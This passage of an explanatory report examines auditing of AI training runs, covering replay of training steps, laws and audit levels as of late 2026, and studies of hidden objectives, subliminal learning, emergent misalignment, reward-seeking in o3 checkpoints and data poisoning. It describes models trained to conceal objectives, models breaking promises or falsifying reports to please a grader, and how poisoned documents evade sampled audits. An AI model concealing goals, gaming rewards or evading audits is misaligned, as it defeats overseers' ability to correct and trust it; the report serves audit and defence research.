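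For training, the developer would also have to restrict gradient routines that add numbers in a varying order, as Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues did, because an auditor can't reproduce an order that nobody recorded. For answers to customers, though, the method already provides a much stricter check than a statistical signature on whether the deployed weights match the audited ones.

### What large pipelines add

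OPEN-1B was trained in one run on one cluster, but a leading developer typically trains a model in several stages, such as long initial training on general text, further training on selected data, fine-tuning on example answers, and reinforcement learning. The auditor needs a record of every stage and must confirm that each one starts from the final weights of the previous stage. If the record omits a stage, the developer could hide undeclared training there, even if every other step replays perfectly.

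In reinforcement learning, the auditor has to reproduce the model's answers and their scores as well as the weight updates. Cankaya's method could help reproduce the answers. The scores may come from another model or from a program that runs code the model wrote, so the declaration must specify the exact version of the scoring model or program. If the chips that generate answers use weights from a few training steps earlier, the record must also show which weights produced each answer.

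Developers also start runs that they later abandon. In Shavit's design, they would have to keep a record of every run on an inspected chip, including small and failed ones, because an auditor can't tell from a slice of weights whether it came from a large run or a small one. Without those records, the auditor can't distinguish an abandoned experiment from a hidden model. Developers could have to store far more data about abandoned models than about the released one.

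Accounting is even harder when a developer spreads training over several data centres, because the auditor needs matching records from all of them. Ansari reports that startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. Software that recognises training jobs also becomes less accurate when a developer splits a job between cloud companies.

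A developer can also stay under a limit on total computation without hiding anything. Ansari cites four ways: fine-tuning an existing model, transferring abilities from a larger model, enlarging a model after its first training, and applying more computation when people use the model. An auditor who only adds up the operations in one training run would miss all of them.

### What the rules require in December 2026

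Most of the main laws and commitments for frontier developers require documents, and a few require outside auditors, but none calls for anyone to recompute a training step.

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a declaration. Its *Annex XI*, reprinted by Prighter, sets out the technical documentation that developers of general-purpose models must prepare, in as much detail as suits the model's size and risk. This includes the number of data points, how the developer obtained and filtered them, the computing used and the training time. According to *Obligations on GPAI providers*, by the law firm Taylor Wessing, developers must keep the documentation up to date and give it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. They must also publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*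 (2025) sets a common minimum for this summary. An authority could compare these documents with one another, but they don't include the ordered batches and checkpoints needed for replay.

The EU also presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, which brings further duties. Ansari found that the EU relies on developers to report how much computing they use and has no independent technical way to check the figures. The same was true of the United States under a 2023 order, which the government has since revoked, and of Britain's voluntary system.

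Three US states, including California and New York, have their own laws. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and that it protects whistleblowers. The whistleblower rules give legal support to one of Baker and colleagues' six layers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

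Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Neither summary mentions replaying training among the laws' requirements.

Six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies have since agreed to deadlines, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are each to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to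 have minimum standards for those controls. The published commitments don't set a deadline for the auditors to finish or mention training records.

### How much assurance an audit gives

"External auditor" can mean someone who interviews staff for three weeks or someone with permanent access to the training cluster. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make the difference clear. The levels cover a company's safety and security as a whole, but they also differ in what an auditor could find out about undeclared training:

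| Level | Length | Undeclared training it could detect | Estimated cost | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | None | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 | Months or longer | None | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Major runs, if compute accounting is good enough | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
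| AAL-4 | Continuous | Even fairly small hidden runs | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, the auditor tests a model through the same kind of access customers have and largely accepts the company's written statements about training. At AAL-2, the auditor also sees samples of training logs, part of the training data, and records of how the company allocated its computing power, and checks that the deployed model is the audited one. AAL-3 adds compute accounting and proof of training, and AAL-4 adds surprise inspections, signed reports from the hardware, and laboratory tests that take sample chips apart.

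Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. An auditor at either level would have to trust that the company had disclosed all its training. The dates for the higher levels depended on major investment starting soon, and they call their cost figures very uncertain. Replay could raise the costs considerably. Repeating 5% of a $100 million run would cost about $5 million, as much as their estimate might allow for a year of auditing at AAL-3.

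## What known training steps reveal about behaviour

If an auditor replays every step of a run, traces each stage back to its starting weights and confirms that customers are using the audited model, it is certain that the developer trained the model as declared. The auditor then knows exactly which texts and settings produced the model. That helps in several ways, but the auditor still has to find out how the model behaves.

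### What an auditor can do with a confirmed declaration

The auditor can rule out undeclared data for the audited steps. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) considers attackers who plant secret loyalties, meaning hidden goals that make a model serve a particular person or group. It treats tamper-proof tracking of all training data as part of the best defence. A company that tracks all its data can filter out poisoned text before training and keep the data for later investigations of the finished model. The note's author expects that defences without such tracking will eventually be inadequate. The note reports no experiments, and Forethought calls it rough.

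If a model does well in a mathematics exam, the auditor can also search the training data for the questions. If the model shows an unwanted behaviour, the auditor can test earlier checkpoints to find out when it appeared. OPEN-1B has 810 segments, so ten tests would narrow the search to one segment, provided that the behaviour persisted after it appeared. That would leave about 470 million tokens to examine instead of 400 billion. Many behaviours probably develop gradually, which would make the search less precise.

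Once the auditor suspects a batch, the developer can remove it and repeat the training from the checkpoint before it. If the suspicious batch came at step 60,000 of OPEN-1B's run, the developer would have to repeat about a quarter of the run, which would take roughly a week on the original cluster. If the behaviour disappears, the batch may have caused it. But removing any batch changes all the later weights a little, so the developer should also repeat the test with a few unsuspicious batches. If the behaviour disappears then too, its disappearance isn't evidence against the suspicious batch in particular.

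Training records also help people challenge decisions. Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues point out in *Auditing AI* that someone contesting a decision made with an AI system could cite poorly cleaned data as a reason to distrust it. But they argue that neither the data nor the training procedure alone can show whether a system meets a given standard. For example, the same data can lead to a hiring system that discriminates or one that doesn't, depending on how the developer uses the data. They recommend testing the trained model.

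### A game with a hidden objective

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could find a problem without knowing what to look for. One group of researchers, the red team, trained a hidden objective into Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Chatbot training often uses a second AI model, called a reward model, to score answers, and makes high-scoring answers more likely. The red team invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. It trained Claude on artificial articles and papers describing these errors, but this training alone didn't make the model exploit them. The team then rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of them.

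Afterwards the model also exploited the other five, and new ones that the researchers introduced during testing. The 52 behaviours had nothing in common except that, according to the articles, reward models scored them highly. Marks and colleagues therefore concluded that the model had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models. The red team also trained it never to disclose this objective.

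Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing how the red team had trained it. Three had a representative sample of the training data, and one had none. The teams also had different levels of access to the model. After an open-ended investigation, each team learned of one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the others.

The three teams with training data succeeded, and the team without it failed. With only four teams, this is weak statistical evidence, because even if data access made no difference, a single failure would fall on the team without data one time in four. How the three teams succeeded is more informative. They found the small set of documents about reward-model errors, and could then read the full list of errors in those documents or ask the model for it.

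The fastest team needed one researcher for 90 minutes and used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features people can interpret. Marks and colleagues later found that an ordinary search of the training data for text about badly behaved AI models worked just as well for finding the same documents.

The tool was more useful when an auditor started from the odd behaviour. A search for a chocolate omelette found only recipes. But while the model was writing one, some of its active features concerned reward-model errors. Switching those features on and off showed that they caused the model to add the chocolate.

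Access to the data was therefore decisive, but largely because some documents stated the answer. Marks and colleagues warn that a real model's faults may not have such a convenient explanation in the data. If an objective arose by accident during reinforcement learning, there might be no document describing it. The documents also made other methods look better than they would in practice. When the researchers gave the model an empty prompt, 2.4% of the resulting texts revealed information about the fictional errors. Marks calls this an artefact and thinks the rate would have been about zero if the red team had mixed the documents into the model's original training.

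Auditing from the model alone is difficult too. *AuditBench* (2026) extended the game to models with many kinds of planted behaviour. Some of these models had been trained to resist questioning. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) reports that the automated auditing systems developers use largely failed on the most resistant models.

### Behaviour transmitted through numbers

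An auditor can search for a document about reward models, but training data can also change a model's behaviour without mentioning it. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the experiment:

1. Researchers instruct a model, called the teacher, to love cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
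2. They discard any answer that contains anything besides numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a second copy of the model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student never receives the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often ends up naming cats more than it did before. In the version by Nief and colleagues, the student trained on 10,000 lists. An auditor could read all of them and confirm every training step without finding any reference to an animal.

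Nief and colleagues found that the effect was fragile. It depended on the LoRA rank, which determines how many weights the fine-tuning adds, and on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using Qwen's usual system prompt, and measured how often its answers mentioned wolves. Before fine-tuning, 8.9% did.

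| LoRA rank | Tested with the same system prompt | Tested without a system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 11.4% |
| 8 | 20.8% | 12.9% |
| 32 | 50.4% | 12.9% |
| 256 | 22.0% | 10.7% |

When Nief and colleagues fine-tuned all the model's weights instead of using LoRA, subliminal learning disappeared. The random seed that the teacher used to generate the numbers mattered much more than the seed for the student's training. They conclude that subliminal learning is an unreliable way to transmit behaviour.

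That would make it less useful to an attacker, but it doesn't make the outcome easier to predict. To predict it, someone reading the declaration would have to know that a liking for wolves transfers at rank 32 but not at rank 2. An auditor who tested the rank-32 model without its system prompt would also miss most of the change.

Later experiments suggest that the effect isn't limited to LoRA. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) demonstrated it while fine-tuning all the weights of a small Pythia model. In that study, the teacher and student didn't need to share starting weights, training data, size or architecture.

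*Beyond Owls* (2026) transmitted a skill instead of a preference. The teacher had learned to count letters with 97.6% accuracy, and the student trained on its answers to unrelated requests. The student became more accurate than the original model, which scored 26.6%, but remained far below the teacher. A student with a different base model didn't improve, scoring 9.8% before training and 9.5% after. The two studies transmitted different things by different methods, so it is unclear when the effect can cross between model families.

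The auditor may not know which behaviour to test for. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student model can acquire its teacher's traits and other traits related to them. Testing only for the expected trait can therefore miss part of the change.

An auditor has a better chance of finding a problem if the declaration also states where each item came from. The number lists look harmless, but a note that a model with unusual instructions wrote them would be a reason to investigate. Forethought suggests that developers take special care with data produced midway through a training run, and recommends adding it only after checking its origin, because an attacker with access to the unfinished model might design harmless-looking text to push its weights in a chosen direction.

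### A narrow fault that spreads

A fault in the training data may have much broader effects than an auditor would expect from seeing it. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security flaws. After 6,000 examples, the model began praising dictators and recommending crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code, according to the summary in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

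Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same kind of flawed code, but with requests that presented it as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. An auditor who searched for insecure code would find it in both datasets. To tell the harmful dataset from the mostly harmless one, the auditor would have to notice the wording of the requests and understand why it mattered.

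The result also depends on the model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and found that misaligned answers rose by 23.1 percentage points on a test of deception. But it cites an earlier study that found no emergent misalignment in Qwen3-32B trained on insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight open models and 13 datasets using the same procedure. Some models had almost identical overall rates of misaligned answers but differed considerably in what they did wrong.

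What the model learned before fine-tuning may be part of the explanation. *Persona Subspace* identified a pattern of internal activity, already present in the original model, that was associated with broad misalignment. Removing this pattern throughout fine-tuning reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to a model that had not been trained on the flawed code produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. The fine-tuning data therefore seems to have strengthened something the model could already do, and an auditor who examined only the fine-tuning stage would have missed it.

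Knowing how a model was trained can still make testing much more effective. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, as a developer might do to repair the damage. The rate of misaligned answers on standard tests fell almost to zero, but some misalignment remained when the prompts resembled the insecure code data. An auditor with only the finished model would probably have passed it, but a declaration that listed the insecure code would have shown the auditor which prompts to try.

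This also weakens Cen and colleagues' claim that an auditor with access to a trained model can determine unambiguously how it would behave. With that access, the auditor can see how the model responds to the inputs they try, and the training record can help them choose those inputs.

### One recipe, many outcomes

Two training runs can use the same data, in the same order and with the same settings, and still produce models that behave differently. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes 60 training runs of a Qwen model with 2 billion weights. Every run used the same 2,400 prompts, mostly moral dilemmas and questions about the model itself, in the same order. After each answer, the training program prompted the model to give itself a reward from 0 to 9, without providing criteria. Half the runs used one wording for this request and half used another. Within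 each half, the runs differed only in their random seeds.

The untrained model always identified itself as Qwen. After training, the models gave various identities, including Llama-3 and the "Guardian Angel of China". Some claimed to have feelings, one produced strings of hyphenated words, and another praised its own answers to justify a high score.

Zhong calls this a toy project, and the set-up probably exaggerated the variation. The seed affects which answers the model writes, and a model that rates its own answers can reinforce early chance differences. An ordinary grader would pull all the runs towards the same standard. But seeds also matter in more conventional training. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, the researchers trained each open model with two seeds, and some models became misaligned both times while others did so only once.

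Variation between seeds doesn't make replay any harder, because the declaration includes the seed. But the auditor can't learn how the model behaves from the value of the seed. Replay only reproduces the model, and somebody still has to test it. A developer also can't use good test results from one run to vouch for another run of the same recipe.

### Reward-seeking during a single run

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) examined how a model changed within one training run. They wanted to know whether reinforcement learning causes what they call reward-seeking, in which a model pursues high scores from its grader (the program that scores its answers) instead of what its developer or users want.

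It is hard to tell from ordinary behaviour whether a model aims to please the grader used in training or to do what the developer intends. Both kinds of model will give the same answers as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, so a complete record of the training could look identical for both.

The researchers separated the two aims by changing what the model believed. They fine-tuned two copies of a checkpoint on thousands of artificial documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty, while the other's reversed these preferences. If the copies' behaviour then differed in line with the grader's described preferences, the model was sensitive to what it believed the grader rewarded.

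They applied this to checkpoints from a run of OpenAI's o3 model that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then choose between keeping the promise and completing a programming task. These were the rates of promise-breaking, from about 300 attempts each:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
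|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern. The researchers also tested four checkpoints on harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, across 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the model sided with the grader more as training went on. This rise was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks but mixed on the other two, and the researchers don't know why. The model's choices between other authorities, such as users and the law, changed comparatively little.

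The researchers tested their method on models they had trained to favour the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified which of these a model had been trained to favour, though it was less reliable for the model trained to favour users. They also examined other explanations for the change, including that later checkpoints had absorbed the documents better, and concluded that none of them accounted for it.

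The o3 result doesn't establish a general rule about reinforcement learning. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and did not find the effect. As a course project, it is weaker evidence than the original study, but it suggests that "reinforcement learning on checkable tasks" is too vague a description to predict reward-seeking.

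To find out whether a particular training run had produced a reward-seeking model, an auditor would have to do a similar experiment on checkpoints from that run. A training record would supply those checkpoints, already linked to the declared run.

### A few documents among millions

All these examples assume that the auditor has confirmed every step. An audit that checks only a sample can miss undeclared data, and a very small amount may be enough to change a model's behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, cite a 2025 study by Souly and colleagues, who found that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and that the number needed stayed roughly constant as the models grew. The largest current models are far bigger than those in the study, so applying the result to them is an extrapolation.

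Suppose that each document has 1,000 tokens. Then 250 of them contain 250,000 tokens, about 5% of the text in a single OPEN-1B training step. If a developer added them without declaring them, and an auditor replayed 41 of the run's 810 segments, or about 5%, the chance of discovery would depend on how the developer had spread them:

| Placement of the 250 documents | Segments affected | Chance of discovery |
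|---|---|---|
| All in one segment | 1 | 5% |
| Divided among ten segments | 10 | 41% |
| Spread at random over the run | About 215 | Over 99.9% |

The developer would therefore prefer to concentrate the documents in one segment. Souly and colleagues' finding, as Banerjee and Aarne report it, doesn't show that 250 documents in one segment would work as well as 250 spread through the data. Later training might also weaken their effect, although a developer could add them near the end. But an audit that misses a single altered segment 95% of the time can't rule out that the developer added them.

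Full replay would expose undeclared documents, but not malicious ones in the declared data, which the developer may not know are there. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories in 2025. The text entered the training data for DeepSeek R1 and allowed users to bypass the model's safety restrictions.

Finding the malicious text by reading a sample would be impractical. OPEN-1B's 400 billion tokens would make 400 million documents of 1,000 tokens each. An auditor who read a million of them at random would have a 47% chance of seeing at least one of 250 malicious documents, and would then have to recognise it. Software can screen the whole collection, but the auditor must have some idea of what to search for. Testing the finished model may not reveal the behaviour either. Cryptographers have proved that,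 under standard assumptions, someone can plant behaviour in certain models that no computationally feasible test can detect.

### Can an audit show which biases are present?

This evidence is hard to reconcile with Donaghy and colleagues' claim that an audit makes an auditor certain which biases may be present in OPEN-1B. If volunteers replay all 80,957 steps and every one matches, they can be certain which texts could have given the model a bias. They can count how often those texts connect certain jobs with men or women, or praise one political party, and use the results to decide what to test.

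Counting the political opinions in the training data wouldn't produce a list of the model's biases. In the subliminal-learning experiments, student models acquired preferences from data that contained only numbers, and other models acquired hostile attitudes from computer code. Such a count would have missed both. The same data also doesn't always produce the same model. When Donaghy and colleagues trained a 16-bit version of OPEN-1B on the same data in the same order, it ended with a noticeably different loss.

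In their introduction, they say that some biases in models with published weights but undisclosed data may be impossible to detect until somebody analyses the subject in question. If the data is published, people know more about where to look, but they still have to test the model on each subject.

Donaghy and colleagues also make the narrower claim that their method can detect backdoors planted with undisclosed data. This is correct, provided somebody replays the affected steps and the auditing software is sound.

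### Making a recipe more predictive

Auditors may be able to infer more from a verified training recipe as researchers learn how training shapes behaviour. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework that measures which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several training set-ups.

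Training on scored answers is a kind of selection. If 20 of a model's 100 answers include reasoning about the grader, and these score 0.8 on average while the rest score 0.5, training on those scores will tend to make such reasoning more common. An auditor with a record of the answers and their scores could calculate the same difference in average score for any trait they could recognise.

*Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to develop the hypothesis that reward-seeking is more likely to emerge when reinforcement-learning tasks are more varied. In that model, reward-seeking could come to dominate even if it was very rare at first, if the tasks are varied enough. If this holds for real models, an auditor could treat a declaration that lists a wide variety of these tasks as a reason to test for reward-seeking. Comparing the training of o3 and Olmo 3 would be one way to examine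 this, but OpenAI hasn't published o3's training tasks.

Other results suggest that training is less chaotic than the variation between seeds implies. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) studied eight models and seven training algorithms. The most important part of the weight changes grew almost linearly, so the researchers could extrapolate from early checkpoints, which made training up to 2.5 times faster while preserving more than 96% of the reasoning performance. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

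Both methods are advances, but they need more than a written training recipe. One uses early checkpoints, and the other uses measurements of the original model. The first predicts reasoning performance, which is weak evidence about honesty or hidden objectives. Trait Selection Decomposition can track a trait only after somebody has thought to measure it, so it would help more with reward-seeking than with a backdoor that nobody suspects.

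Better data screening could help with backdoors. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) investigates whether training on an example would change the weights in a similar direction to training on the harmful answer it leads to. If this proves reliable, an auditor could trace a harmful answer to examples that don't obviously resemble it, or a developer could screen for such examples before training.

An attacker can adapt to any filter they can test against. Forethought therefore proposes contests in which one team tries to poison a model and another tries to stop it with filters and audits. The attackers would gradually gain more power, such as unlimited attempts against the filter or access to the unfinished weights, until they succeeded. The defenders would then look for the least expensive countermeasure, which might be as simple as keeping the filter's details secret.
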